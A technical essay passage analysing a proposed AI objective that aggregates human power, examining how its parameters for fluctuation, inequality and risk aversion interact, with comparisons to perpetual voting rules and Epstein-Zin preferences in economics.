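### One person's swings and everyone's swings

With only one person, P is ξI, so the term for each moment is 2^(−ηξI) and the effective penalty on that person's fluctuation is ηξ. For example, with η = 1 and ξ = 2, a path between 1 and 3 bits has a steady equivalent of 1.46 bits, the same as with η = 2 and ξ = 1. A designer who raises ξ to make the system fairer between people also makes it smooth each person's power more strongly.

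The same product applies to a group whose members all rise and fall in step, because P then differs from ξI only by a constant. If only one person in a large group fluctuates, however, η has almost no effect. Let S be everyone else's combined lack of power, which stays constant, and let x be the lack of power of the person who fluctuates. When x is small compared with S,

(S + x)^η ≈ S^η + η·S^(η−1)·x

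Only x = 2^(−ξI) changes from one moment to the next, so the objective ranks this person's paths by the sum of x over time, and the effective penalty is ξ alone. The approximation is already good with a hundred people. If 99 have a steady 2 bits and one alternates between 1 and 3, then with η = 2 and ξ = 1 that person's path is equivalent to a steady 1.67 bits, while the approximation gives 1.68.

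The table shows the steady equivalent of a path between 1 and 3 bits, in bits of individual power:

| ξ | η | One person in a large group | Everyone in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.68 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.68 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

The formula also penalizes individual fluctuation, but mainly through the parameter for fairness between people. It penalizes shared swings more than individual ones when η is above 1, and less when η is below 1. Setting η close to 0 removes the extra penalty on shared swings but not the penalty on one person's fluctuation. A designer who wants to protect whoever is weakest at each moment while staying neutral about fluctuation within a single life can't do both with this formula.

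### Adding up each person's power over time first

In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham describe the opposite order. The system first combines each person's power over time into a lifetime figure and then combines these figures across people. When there is no uncertainty and ρ = 1, the formulas are

Lₕ = −log₂ (2^(−ηIₕ₀) + γₕ·2^(−ηIₕ₁) + γₕ²·2^(−ηIₕ₂) + …)

L′ = −log₂ (2^(−ξL₁) + 2^(−ξL₂) + … + 2^(−ξLₙ))

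Here Iₕ₀ is person h's power now, Iₕ₁ is their power at the next moment, and γₕ is the discount factor for that person's future, which could reflect life expectancy.

Without discounting, this version ranks swapping and together equal for any η and ξ, because each person has one moment at 1 bit and one at 2 bits either way. It can distinguish swapping from a case that the main formula treats as identical. Suppose that person A has 1 bit at both moments and person B has 2 bits at both. With η = ξ = 2, the losses are:

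| Case | People first, then time | Time first, then people |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping (A: 1, 2; B: 2, 1) | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Together (A: 1, 2; B: 1, 2) | 0.266 | 0.195 |
| Fixed ranks (A: 1, 1; B: 2, 2) | 0.195 | 0.266 |

For given levels of individual power, the main formula gives the same score whether two people take turns being the weaker one or one of them is always weaker. This holds whatever the parameters, because P ignores who holds which level of power. That is a serious gap in an objective that is supposed to distribute power fairly.

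The alternative order also separates the two parameters, so that only η affects how strongly it smooths one person's power and only ξ affects how strongly it evens out differences between lives. But it scores swapping higher than fixed ranks only if ξ is greater than 1. With ξ = 1, the value Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025, the two tie. If η is also 1 and everyone has the same discount factor, the order of aggregation makes no difference.

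Heitzig and Potham give four reasons for combining people first, which they call pragmatic:

- P is a measure of humanity's power at a given moment, so it can be used to compare generations or to weigh human power against that of AI systems.
- The term −2^(−ηP) can serve as a reward for each moment, which makes standard reinforcement learning methods available.
- P and the long-term measure together can set a limit on what an AI system may do while it helps a particular user. For example, designers could forbid actions after which the expected long-term score is worse than if total power stayed at its present level forever.
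- Economists who study growth and climate policy usually combine people first when they compare generations, although the opposite order is more popular in welfare philosophy.

These are good reasons to have P available, especially in a system that has to compute its objective one step at a time. They don't show that it is fair to ignore who is weak at which moment. That depends partly on the separate question of whether evenness within one life matters morally.

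### Taking turns

People often accept fluctuation in their own power for the sake of equality, which makes most sense when power is hard to divide. Heitzig and Potham find that their system would generally split resources equally between two people, unless power rises so steeply with resources that concentrating them produces a higher total. Suppose an office gives its holder 3 bits of power and the other person 0, but gives each person only half a bit if they share it. With ξ = 1, the combined lack of power is 1.13 if one person holds the office and 1.41 if they share it, so the system prefers a single holder. The main formula then gives it no direct reason to let the two people alternate.

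Aristotle discussed this situation in the *Politics*, in the fourth century BC. He thought it might be better for the same people always to rule, just as a shoemaker does better to remain a shoemaker. Where citizens are equals, however, he considered it just for them to share office, ruling and being ruled in turn. He also described this alternation as part of the liberty on which democracies are based. On his account, a citizen who steps down loses power so that someone else can hold office.

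A penalty on individual fluctuation counts against such an arrangement. If two people alternate in the office above, each person's power moves between 0 and 3 bits, with a steady equivalent of 0.83 bits at η = 1. If one of them holds it permanently, the two steady equivalents are 3 and 0 bits, an average of 1.5. An objective that averaged people's steady equivalents would therefore favour permanent office. Reversing this result takes a sufficiently strong aversion to inequality between whole lives.

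The problem is smaller for short waits, since a person's power today includes goals they can attain later. With ζ = 2 and a discount factor of 0.99, someone who has 2 sure options now and will certainly have 2 more in 10 steps has 1.86 bits of power today. This falls to 1.18 bits if the wait is 100 steps, and to 1 bit if the extra options never come. The main formula can thus favour a quick and reliable rotation over permanent exclusion, but a distant turn adds little to a person's measured power.

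Combining time first would not guarantee that a system keeps to a rotation either, because the formula in the appendix counts only present and future power. Suppose the system plans to give an office to person A now and to person B at the next and final moment. When that moment comes, A's turn is in the past and no longer affects the score. Giving the office to A again then scores the same as giving it to B, or higher if A would get slightly more power from it. To keep to its plan, the system would need a record of who has already had a turn, or a commitment it cannot break.

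### Limits on how long anyone waits

Researchers in computational social choice, who study voting with mathematical methods, have developed rules that keep such a record. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) describes five friends who have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. A majority vote would always choose French food, while a fair arrangement would choose French food 60% of the time and Indian food 40%.

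One of Lackner's rules, Perpetual Consensus, achieves this by changing the weight of each vote. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and the option whose supporters have the most total weight wins. The winners then lose a total of 5 in weight, 1 for each person in the group, split equally among the winners. Afterwards, everyone gains 1. In the dinner example, French food wins the first vote by 3 to 2. Its supporters' weights fall to ⅓ each, while the other two people's rise to 2, so Indian food wins the second vote by 4 to 1. The next three dinners are French, Indian and French, after which all the weights are back at 1. Fewer people get the food they want under this rule, an average of 2.6 per dinner compared with 3 under majority voting. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) studies this kind of loss for several standards of fair representation.

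Lackner uses the term "dry spell" for a run of decisions that a voter disagrees with. Under majority voting, a dry spell can last forever. Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Reset both limit its length. Under Perpetual Reset, a voter's weight grows by 1 after each loss and returns to 1 after a win. Lackner and Maly (2023), in *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting*, add a third rule that limits dry spells, Perpetual Phragmén. It treats each decision as a burden that some of its supporters must carry, and it chooses the option that keeps the burden per person lowest.

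| Rule | With n voters, dry spells are shorter than | Longest dry spell the limit allows with 5 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (approval) voting | No limit | No limit |
| Perpetual Reset | 2n − 2 | 7 |
| Perpetual Phragmén | 2n − 1 | 8 |
| Perpetual Consensus | (n² + 3n)/4 | 9 |

A rule can keep waits short and still give some people more than their fair share. In the dinner example, Perpetual Reset alternates between French and Indian food, so nobody waits for more than one dinner, but the two people who like Indian food get their way half the time instead of 40%. A rule can also give people fair totals but make some of them wait a long time. Lackner and Maly prove that no rule can limit dry spells if its weights depend only on how often each voter has won, or only on how often each has lost. Such a rule ignores when the wins occurred, so a voter with a long winning streak can then lose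 for an arbitrarily long time.

Apart from discounting, both of Heitzig and Potham's formulas ignore the order of moments. Two people who each hold an office half the time could change places every month or every twenty years. If their power in and out of office were the same either way, the formulas would rank the two arrangements equal. A limit on how long anyone can go with little power favours monthly changes, while the penalties on change that Gilboa and Shalev studied favour twenty-year terms. Frequent fluctuation may be what keeps the arrangement fair for people who share an office.

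A limit on dry spells is still a weak guarantee, because it allows a voter to lose nearly every time. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, ask when a rule can ensure that everyone loses only rarely. If two people disagree every time, one of them must lose at least half of the decisions. But if conflicts are rare enough, a suitable rule can keep each person's share of losses close to zero in the long run. Always siding with the person who has lost most often doesn't achieve this. Even with only two options and no pair of voters conflicting more than once, it can leave someone dissatisfied with about half of all decisions. An objective with an extremely large ξ, which depends almost entirely on the weakest person, might have a similar flaw if it also kept a record of the past.

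These rules also depend on people taking part. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) simulated groups of 20 voters, split into a majority of 14 and a minority of 6, over 50 rounds. Dry spells grew longer when some voters were absent. Having an AI delegate vote for each absent person, based on that person's earlier votes, mostly restored the results of full participation, and fairness remained fairly stable until people missed more than half of the rounds. Smaller minorities tended to have longer dry spells. The voters and their preferences were simulated, so the results don't show how well delegates would represent real people.

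The guarantees are most useful for small groups. In a town of 10,000 people that votes once a week, Perpetual Phragmén allows a dry spell of up to 19,998 votes, or about 385 years. Lackner and Maly prove that no lower limit holds for that rule. For large populations, a useful limit on how long anyone goes without power would have to come from something other than taking turns at a single shared decision, such as giving each person separate areas of life to decide for themselves.

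## Why separate aversion to fluctuation from aversion to risk?

The penalties on fluctuation described so far apply even when the future is certain. Designers may also want an AI system to avoid gambles with people's power, and may care more about one aim than the other. The standard economic model of choice over time doesn't let them weight the two separately, because a single curve determines both aversion to fluctuation and aversion to risk. Economists have looked for ways to separate them since the 1970s, mainly when studying people's consumption of goods and services.

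### One curve for two attitudes

In the standard model, a person's welfare is a discounted sum of expected utility:

W = E[u(c₀) + β·u(c₁) + β²·u(c₂) + …]

Here c₀ is consumption now, c₁ is consumption in the next period, and β (beta) is a discount factor slightly below 1. E stands for the average over all possible courses of events, weighted by their probabilities. The utility function u converts consumption into value on a concave scale. The usual choice is

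u(c) = c^(1−θ) / (1−θ)

where a larger θ (theta) makes the curve bend more, and θ = 1 stands for the logarithm. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion. Someone who would give up 5% of their consumption to avoid a gamble over a given percentage of it would give up 5% whether they were rich or poor.

The same θ determines how a person spreads consumption over time. Suppose that giving up one unit now brings 1 + r units in the next period. The person keeps shifting consumption until a further exchange brings no gain, which happens when

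c₁/c₀ = (β(1 + r))^(1/θ)

If the return 1 + r rises by 1%, later consumption therefore rises by about 1/θ percent relative to present consumption. The number 1/θ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. With θ = 2 the elasticity is 0.5, so a 10% rise in 1 + r increases the ratio of later to present consumption by about 5%. A person with a very low elasticity keeps consumption nearly even whatever the return.

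The elasticity is thus the inverse of risk aversion. In *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016) trace this link to the assumption that utility adds up across periods, and call its implications counterintuitive.

For example, one person consumes 2 units at half of all moments and 8 units at the other half, on a schedule known in advance. Another faces a single coin toss that gives them either 2 units at every moment or 8 at every moment. With θ = 2 and no discounting, each prospect is worth the same as a steady 3.2 units. Changing θ changes this figure equally for both people, because the model averages over moments the same way it averages over possible outcomes.

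This rules out some ordinary preferences. A medical student may live on very little for years because a high income will follow, and also insure everything they own. The student accepts unevenness over time but avoids gambles, which would require θ to be both low and high.

Financial markets present a similar difficulty. Shares have earned much more than bonds on average, and Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, take this as evidence that societies treat variation across uncertain outcomes differently from variation over time. In the standard model, only a large θ can explain why investors demand so much extra return for holding shares. But a large θ also implies that people in a growing economy would save only at very high interest rates, and safe rates have usually been low.

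### Two steps instead of one

Larry Selden published a way to separate aversion to fluctuation from aversion to risk in 1978. He considered a person whose consumption is certain now and uncertain later. His method first replaces the uncertain consumption with its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person finds equally good, and then compares this amount with present consumption. Each step has its own curve, so either attitude can change without the other.

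In the same year, David Kreps and Evan Porteus published a theory for many periods, which starts from the last period and works backwards. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, writes their rule as

value now = u(c) + β·φ⁻¹(E[φ(value next)])

The function u determines how willing a person is to move consumption over time, and φ (phi) determines their additional caution about risk. If φ is a straight line, it has no effect and the model reduces to the standard one.

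Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, in 1989, and Philippe Weil, in 1990, gave the two curves the convenient forms that most economists now use. Let R be risk aversion and let θ now stand only for aversion to fluctuation, so that the elasticity is 1/θ. The Epstein-Zin formula then has two lines:

M = (E[Vₙₑₓₜ^(1−R)])^(1/(1−R))

V = ((1−β)·c^(1−θ) + β·M^(1−θ))^(1/(1−θ))

The first line covers risk. Vₙₑₓₜ is the uncertain value of the person's situation in the next period, and M is its certainty equivalent. A larger R pulls M towards the worst outcome. The second line covers time by combining present consumption c with M, and a larger θ pulls the result, V, towards the lower of the two. Because the weights 1−β and β sum to 1, a constant level of consumption has a value equal to that level, so V is a steady equivalent. If R = θ, the two exponents cancel and the formula ranks all prospects as the standard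 model does.

A case with two equally weighted periods shows the separation. In the first prospect, a person has 2 units now and 8 later for sure. In the second, a coin toss before the first period gives them 2 units in both periods or 8 units in both. In the third, they have 4 units now, and a toss decides whether they get 2 or 8 later. The table gives the steady equivalents:

| θ | R | 2 now, 8 later | Toss: always 2 or always 8 | 4 now, toss for 2 or 8 later |
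|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.20 | 2.38 | 2.98 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.50 | 3.20 | 3.59 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.50 | 2.38 | 3.14 |

Raising R from 2 to 5 lowers the value of the toss but doesn't change the value of the foreseen swing. Lowering θ from 2 to 0.5 greatly raises the value of the swing but doesn't affect the toss. The value of the third prospect depends on both parameters because it contains both risk and unevenness.

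Unlike in the standard model, value under the formula also depends on how long bad luck lasts. Stanca compares one coin toss that fixes all future consumption with a fresh toss in every period. In the standard model the two are equally good, since each period has the same even chance of a high or a low level. Under the formula, fresh tosses can be better because good luck in one period can make up for bad luck in another. With θ = 2 and R = 5, two periods of fresh tosses between 2 and 8 are worth as much as a steady 2.51 units, compared with 2.38 for the single toss.

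Stanca calls this dislike of lasting risks correlation aversion and applies it to taxation in a simplified model where children partly inherit their parents' earning capacity. Under the standard model, stronger inheritance has little effect on how progressive the best income tax is, but with correlation aversion it makes the best tax considerably more progressive. An objective for power involves a similar choice, because someone who might have 1 bit of power for life is in a different position from someone who might have 1 bit this year and faces a new draw next year. However, the extra parameter has a side effect. When R is greater than θ, the formula gives a gamble a higher value if the person learns the outcome early, even if they can't use the news.

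### From consumption to bits of power

The economists' parameter can be converted into Heitzig and Potham's η by treating the number of a person's options as the thing consumed. A person with P bits of power has 2^P options. With c = 2^P, the standard utility function for θ > 1 becomes

u = −2^(−(θ−1)P) / (θ−1)

Apart from the constant in the denominator, this is the term −2^(−ηP) in the power objective, with η = θ − 1. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 1/θ, so

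elasticity = 1/(1 + η)

An elasticity of 0.5 therefore corresponds to η = 1. Heitzig and Potham don't make this conversion in their paper. It follows from comparing the two formulas, and it holds for one person when the parameter for inequality between people is 1.

θ exceeds η by 1 because the definition of power contains a logarithm. An objective that averages bits has η = 0 and an elasticity of 1. Heitzig and Potham require η to be positive, which restricts the elasticity to values below 1, since an elasticity above 1 corresponds to a negative η. Someone with θ = 0.6 has an elasticity of about 1.67 and an η of −0.4. For this person, alternating between 2 and 8 options is as good as a steady 4.4. That is less than the average of 5 options, so the person dislikes fluctuation in options, but it equals about 2.14 bits, which is more than the average of 2 bits, so they seem to like fluctuation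 in bits.

For power, the elasticity describes how readily an AI system would delay a person's options to give them more later. Suppose each option given up now brings 1.1 options at the next moment. Without discounting, a system with η = 1 would give the person about 5% more options later than now, and a system with η = 0.1 would give them about 9% more.

### How a single parameter misleads

Using one number for both aversion to fluctuation and aversion to risk can cause problems in climate policy. Most of the damage from today's emissions lies decades ahead and is very uncertain, so the analysis depends both on how much weight it gives the future and on how cautious society is.

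Many governments use a formula called the Ramsey rule to decide how much to discount future benefits. Groom and Maddison (2013), in *Non-identical Quadruplets*, derive it from the standard model:

discount rate = δ + θ·g

Here δ (delta) is a discount on welfare just because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption. The product θg is the wealth effect, which discounts an extra pound in the future because it will do less for people if they are richer. When Groom and Maddison wrote, the British Treasury used δ = 1.5%, θ = 1 and g = 2%, which gives a discount rate of 3.5%. Their own estimate of θ for the United Kingdom was 1.5, which raises the rate to 4.5%. A benefit of £1 million in a hundred years is worth about £32,000 today at 3.5%, and about £12,000 at 4.5%.

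Uncertainty about growth works in the other direction. If growth varies independently from year to year with variance σ², the rule becomes

discount rate = δ + θ·g − ½·θ(θ + 1)·σ²

The last term reflects the reason to save more when the future might turn out poor. It rises with θ but stays small when growth is steady. Suppose growth averages 2% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Raising θ from 1 to 2 then adds 2 percentage points to the discount rate through the wealth effect and subtracts only 0.08 points through the last term. On these figures, θ would have to reach almost 50 before a further increase lowered the rate. An analyst who raises θ to express greater concern about risk would therefore usually give the future less weight. The last term is larger where growth is more erratic, as it typically is in developing countries.

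Daniel and colleagues measured the consequences in a climate model with Epstein-Zin preferences. Their model divides the years from 2015 to 2400 into a few long periods. At each decision point, society learns more about how badly warming damages the economy and chooses how much to cut emissions. In their base case, risk aversion is 7 and the elasticity is 0.9, so θ is about 1.1. The optimal price on carbon dioxide in this case is high in the early years and later declines as the uncertainty resolves and technology makes cuts cheaper.

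When a single parameter for both aversions was raised to levels that match financial markets, the early carbon price fell to nearly zero, whereas greater risk aversion raised the price under Epstein-Zin preferences. The price fell because of the wealth effect. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year, people in 2100 will consume about 3.5 times as much as people did in 2015. Ignoring uncertainty and pure time discounting, a dollar of damage in 2100 then counts as about 25 cents in 2015 with θ = 1.1, but as about one seven-thousandth of a dollar with θ = 7, so that even severe damage hardly matters.

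Daniel and colleagues also calculated what it would cost to wait. They set emission cuts to zero in the first period and asked how much extra consumption people would need during that time to be as well off as without the delay:

| Delay | Annual loss during the delay, as a share of consumption |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 11% |
| 10 years | 23% |
| 15 years | 36% |

These figures depend heavily on the assumed risk of catastrophe, and Daniel and colleagues describe their temperature threshold for catastrophe as ad hoc. The elasticity and the pure discount rate also strongly affect the early carbon price. The comparison between the two kinds of preferences is more informative than any single price, because it holds the climate assumptions fixed. Using a newer model, Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2024) likewise find in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* that, across a variety of specifications,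 the risk of high long-term damages justifies stringent cuts in the near term.

An objective for power can mislead its designers in the same way. Suppose people have 2 bits of power now and the AI system expects them to have 5 bits later. Before any discounting, the curved scale counts a small gain in later power 2^(−3η) times as much as an equal gain now, which is one eighth for η = 1 and one sixty-fourth for η = 2. A designer who raised η to make the system more careful about future disempowerment would instead make it give less weight to the future.

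If the system expects people's power to fall, the effect reverses. When power drops from 2 bits to 1, a small later gain counts twice as much as a present one for η = 1 and four times as much for η = 2. Similarly, *Inequality aversion and the environment* (Venmans and Groom, 2019) points out that if environmental quality declines at typical projected rates, the paper's estimates of inequality aversion imply a negative discount rate for environmental quality, so future improvements count for more than present ones.

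Whether a higher η favours the future or the present thus depends on the system's forecast. A separate parameter for risk would let designers ask for more caution without changing this trade-off. Heitzig and Potham's ρ may appear to be such a parameter, but it may not be one.

### What people say about risk and unevenness

Surveys suggest that people don't dislike risk and unevenness to the same degree. If they did, a single parameter might still be acceptable. In *Siblings, not triplets*, Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009) asked more than 3,000 people about risk, income inequality between places and income inequality over time, in the context of climate change. The standard model requires the three attitudes to be identical, but they were only weakly correlated. Atkinson and colleagues conclude that evidence about risk or inequality may be a poor guide to the elasticity of intertemporal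 substitution.

Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, put more detailed questions to a smaller sample. Interviewers telephoned 278 Americans in February 2005 and reached 207 of them again in August. To measure risk aversion, they asked people to choose between a job with a guaranteed income and one that might pay more or less. To measure attitudes to time, they asked people whether they would make a necessary purchase now or a year later, first supposing that their income would stay the same and then that it would double.

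In the questions about inequality, respondents judged where money would make a bigger difference, for example $1,000 for a family with their own income or $4,000 for a family with twice that income. Someone who thinks both would make the same difference has a θ of 2, because doubling income then divides the value of a dollar by four. A fourth set of questions, for parents of adult children, was about gifts to those children.

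The median θ ranged from 0.6 to 13.2, depending on the type of question. It was lowest for unevenness over time and higher for risk. Two measures of risk aversion had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and two measures of inequality aversion had a correlation of 0.84, but the correlation between risk aversion and inequality aversion was about 0.3. Resistance to moving consumption over time was virtually uncorrelated with any of these measures.

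The sample was small, the choices were hypothetical, and Kimball and colleagues warn that the questions were hard to answer. Random errors could make two related attitudes look unrelated, but the analysis allows for such errors. Measures of the same attitude were also highly correlated, so people probably weren't just guessing.

Groom and Maddison's estimates of θ don't show that aversion to fluctuation equals aversion to risk, though they may seem to, because none of the four methods behind them measures attitudes to gambles directly. Groom and Maddison used income tax schedules, household saving, spending on different goods and reported well-being to estimate θ for the United Kingdom. They found no statistically significant differences between the four results, so they combined them into the figure of 1.5. The difference between the two aversions is clearest where researchers ask about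 each of them.

A single number may not describe even people's attitudes to unevenness alone. Venmans and Groom collected 40,747 answers from 363 people about projects to improve air quality, forests for recreation or soil fertility. Respondents chose between a large improvement in a region with a good environment and a smaller improvement in a region with a worse one. In some questions, the projects also took place at different times, while the environment was otherwise improving or declining. Respondents' aversion to inequality, θ, was 3 between regions at the same time, 2 over time when the environment was declining and 1.4 when it was improving. The curved scale in Heitzig and Potham's objective can't reproduce both of the last two figures, because its η is the same whether power rises or falls.

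### Estimates of the elasticity

Economists have mostly estimated the elasticity from behaviour instead of surveys, using how consumption growth responds to changes in interest rates or other returns. *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek, Horvath and colleagues, 2013) gathered 2,735 estimates from 169 published studies covering 104 countries. The mean was 0.5, or 0.7 when each study was weighted equally.

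The averages for individual countries differ widely. The next table lists the six countries with more than 50 estimates each. It converts each elasticity into the corresponding η and shows what a person's path between 1 and 3 bits would then be worth:

| Estimate | Elasticity | η | Steady equivalent in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.96 |
| Mean with equal weight for each study | 0.7 | 0.43 | 1.85 |
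| United States | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.78 |
| United Kingdom, and mean of all estimates | 0.5 | 1 | 1.68 |
| Canada | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.55 |
| Israel | 0.2 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Sweden | 0.1 | 9 | 1.11 |

The objective would be close to a plain average of bits with the Japanese figure, but would depend almost entirely on the worst moment with the Swedish one. People in these two countries probably do not differ so much. The results also depend on method, and Havranek and colleagues show that estimates vary widely even among studies of Japan alone. Economists have used values from 0.2 to 2 in their models.

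Only about 5% of the collected estimates come from models that separate the elasticity from risk aversion. Failing to separate them matters when researchers derive the elasticity from a curve they fitted partly to people's behaviour towards risk. It matters less for studies that observe how consumption responds to interest rates, since the elasticity describes that response.

Havranek and colleagues found higher elasticities in richer countries and in countries where more households own shares. Studies of only rich households or asset owners report elasticities 0.21 higher on average. One explanation is that poor households spend most of their money on food, rent and other necessities, which they can't easily postpone. Another is that many of them can't borrow. In that case, a low estimate reflects people's limited ability to shift spending over time and is weak evidence of how much they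 mind unevenness.

If the first explanation is correct and power resembles consumption, a swing of a given number of bits should harm people more when they have few options, but Heitzig and Potham's formula penalizes it equally at every level of power.

### Why the figures may not carry over to power

Converting the mean elasticity of 0.5 to η = 1 assumes that options behave like consumption, so that 10% more options are worth as much as 10% more goods. Whether this holds depends on how options grow with income. If doubling a person's income quadruples their options, because they can afford twice as many choices in each of two areas of life, an elasticity of 0.5 for consumption corresponds to η = 0.5.

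Heitzig and Potham consider a still steeper relationship plausible, in which power in bits is proportional to money, so each additional fixed sum doubles the number of options. This would hold if people can use the money to pay others to make independent choices in their favour. If power is proportional to money, no single η matches a constant elasticity for consumption. For small swings, the matching η is θ/(P × ln 2), so θ = 2 gives an η of about 1.4 for a person with 2 bits of power and about 0.3 for a person with 10 bits.

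Power also differs from consumption because a person's power today already includes goals they will attain only later. A student with few options now but good prospects has low consumption and fairly high power, so the student's power varies less over time than their consumption, even before η is applied. A value of η taken from consumption would penalize only the remaining unevenness, most of which comes from sudden losses and long periods with poor prospects. The consumption studies don't show how strongly people object to those in particular.

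Power also has no interest rate. The consumption estimates are based on how people move spending between years, by saving or borrowing, when the return changes. People do give up options now to have more later, for example by training for a profession, but they can't usually save freedom of movement or the right to vote for later use. Researchers would have to ask people directly about swings in power, as Venmans and Groom did for the environment, and describe what a person can and can't do at each stage.

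Even with good answers to such questions, designers would face a moral decision. The consumption studies measure how much unevenness people accept in their own lives, usually for a return that they will receive. An AI system that penalizes fluctuation would make this trade-off for other people, some of whom might prefer a different one.

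## Does the proposed power objective keep the two apart?

In the 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's objective, η sets both the aversion to fluctuation and the aversion to risk. The 2026 version adds a parameter, ρ, that can separate them. However, the objective is recursive only when ρ = 1, which makes the two aversions equal again.

### One reward for both

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham gave their AI system a reward at every moment and had it maximize the expected discounted sum of these rewards. For one person, with the parameter for inequality between people at 1, the reward is −2^(−ηP). Where the next state was uncertain, they averaged over the possibilities, as standard axioms suggest, so the curvature that penalizes fluctuation also penalizes gambles. With η = 1.1, the value in their simulation, a known alternation between 1 and 3 bits and a single coin toss that gives a person either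 1 or 3 bits for life both have a steady equivalent of 1.65 bits.

Suppose an operation will leave a patient with either 3 bits or 1 bit of power for life, with equal chances, and that without it the patient keeps a steady 1.5 bits. With η = 1.1, the objective favours the operation. A designer might raise η to 3 with the sole aim of spreading power more evenly over time. The operation would then be equivalent to a steady 1.33 bits, so the objective would favour not operating.

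Heitzig and Potham also associate the exponent ζ in their power measure with risk aversion. This exponent lowers a person's measured present power when attaining their goals depends on luck, but how the objective treats uncertainty about their future power depends on η.

### What ρ adds

The 2026 objective is

L = −log₂ E[(2^(−ηP₀) + γ·2^(−ηP₁) + γ²·2^(−ηP₂) + …)^ρ]

The sum in round brackets is the discounted lack of power along one course of events, and E is the average over all possible courses. If ρ is greater than 1, a course with twice the lack of power counts more than twice as much.

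Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from five axioms, most of which resemble their axioms for time. One requires L to depend only on how likely each value of T is, where T is the score of a single course of events. The axioms allow a plain average of T, a negative ρ that rewards uncertainty, or a positive ρ that penalizes it. As with η, Heitzig and Potham choose a positive ρ, here because they want the system to reduce uncertainty. A designer could leave out this penalty on risk and still satisfy all five axioms.

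To see how strong the penalty is, one can replace each course of events by its steady equivalent, x. Let W be the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … over all moments, which is the same for all courses of equal length. The lack of power along a course is then W·2^(−ηx), and the objective becomes

L = −log₂ E[2^(−ηρx)] − ρ·log₂ W

The last term is a constant. The rest has the same form as the penalty on fluctuation, with ηρ in place of η. The objective's aversion to fluctuation is therefore η, and its aversion to risk in the steady equivalent is η times ρ. The table gives steady equivalents in bits, without discounting:

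| η | ρ | Known alternation between 1 and 3 bits | One toss: always 1 or always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.68 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.68 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

Raising ρ lowers the value of the toss and leaves the value of the alternation unchanged, as a separate parameter for risk should. Raising η lowers both, so a designer who wants to change only the attitude to fluctuation must also adjust ρ in the opposite direction to keep the product of the two constant. Setting ρ = 1 makes the objective exactly as averse to risk as to fluctuation, though it may look like a neutral setting. The objective is neutral about risk in bits only when ρ is close to 0.

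When nothing is uncertain, L equals ρT, so doubling ρ also doubles every difference between scores. Heitzig and Potham's system chooses actions at random, with odds that depend on these differences. With the degree of maximization set to 5, as in their 2025 simulation, if one action's T is 0.1 higher than another's, the odds of choosing it over the other are 1.4 to 1 when ρ = 1 and 2 to 1 when ρ = 2. A designer who raises ρ to make the system more cautious about risk therefore also makes it favor higher-scoring actions more strongly, unless they lower the degree of maximization by the same factor.

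### Why only ρ = 1 is recursive

Let D stand for 2^(−L), so that a smaller D is better. With ρ = 1, D is the expected lack of power from now on, and

D(now) = 2^(−ηP₀) + γ·E[D(next)]

To evaluate the present state, the system needs only present power and the value of D in each possible next state. It can start from the last moment and work backwards.

This fails for other values of ρ. Take ρ = 2, and let a be the present lack of power and S the uncertain sum from the next moment on. Then

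E[(a + γS)²] = a² + 2aγ·E[S] + γ²·E[S²]

The formula uses both E[S] and E[S²], but the scores of the next states give only E[S²]. The weight of E[S] also depends on a, so how the system should rank two futures depends on how much power people have before either begins.

A system could compute both E[S] and E[S²] for a fixed plan. Finding the best plan is harder, because working backwards assumes that whatever is best from the next moment on is also best as part of the whole plan.

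Much of the 2026 proposal relies on ρ = 1. Standard learning methods depend on it, and Heitzig and Potham expect their planned algorithms for large environments to benefit from it. Their proof about when the system would let people pause or destroy it assumes ρ = 1, as does one version of a safeguard in which the system plans for a small chance that it becomes corrupted. A working system would therefore probably use ρ = 1, and its designers could not set the two aversions separately.

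### A choice that reverses

Suppose η = 1, ρ = 2 and there is almost no discounting. A person has 0 bits of power at the first moment. At the second, they will have either a sure 0.74 bits or an even chance of 3 or 0.19 bits. Each moment stands for a long period, because Heitzig and Potham's measure would count near-term prospects as present power.

At the first moment, the lack of power is 1. At the second, it is 0.599 with the sure option and either 0.125 or 0.877 with the gamble. The objective prefers the smaller expected square:

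| Evaluated from | Sure 0.74 bits | Gamble on 3 or 0.19 bits | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First moment | 1.599² = 2.56 | Average of 1.125² and 1.877² = 2.39 | Gamble |
| Second moment | 0.599² = 0.36 | Average of 0.125² and 0.877² = 0.39 | Sure option |

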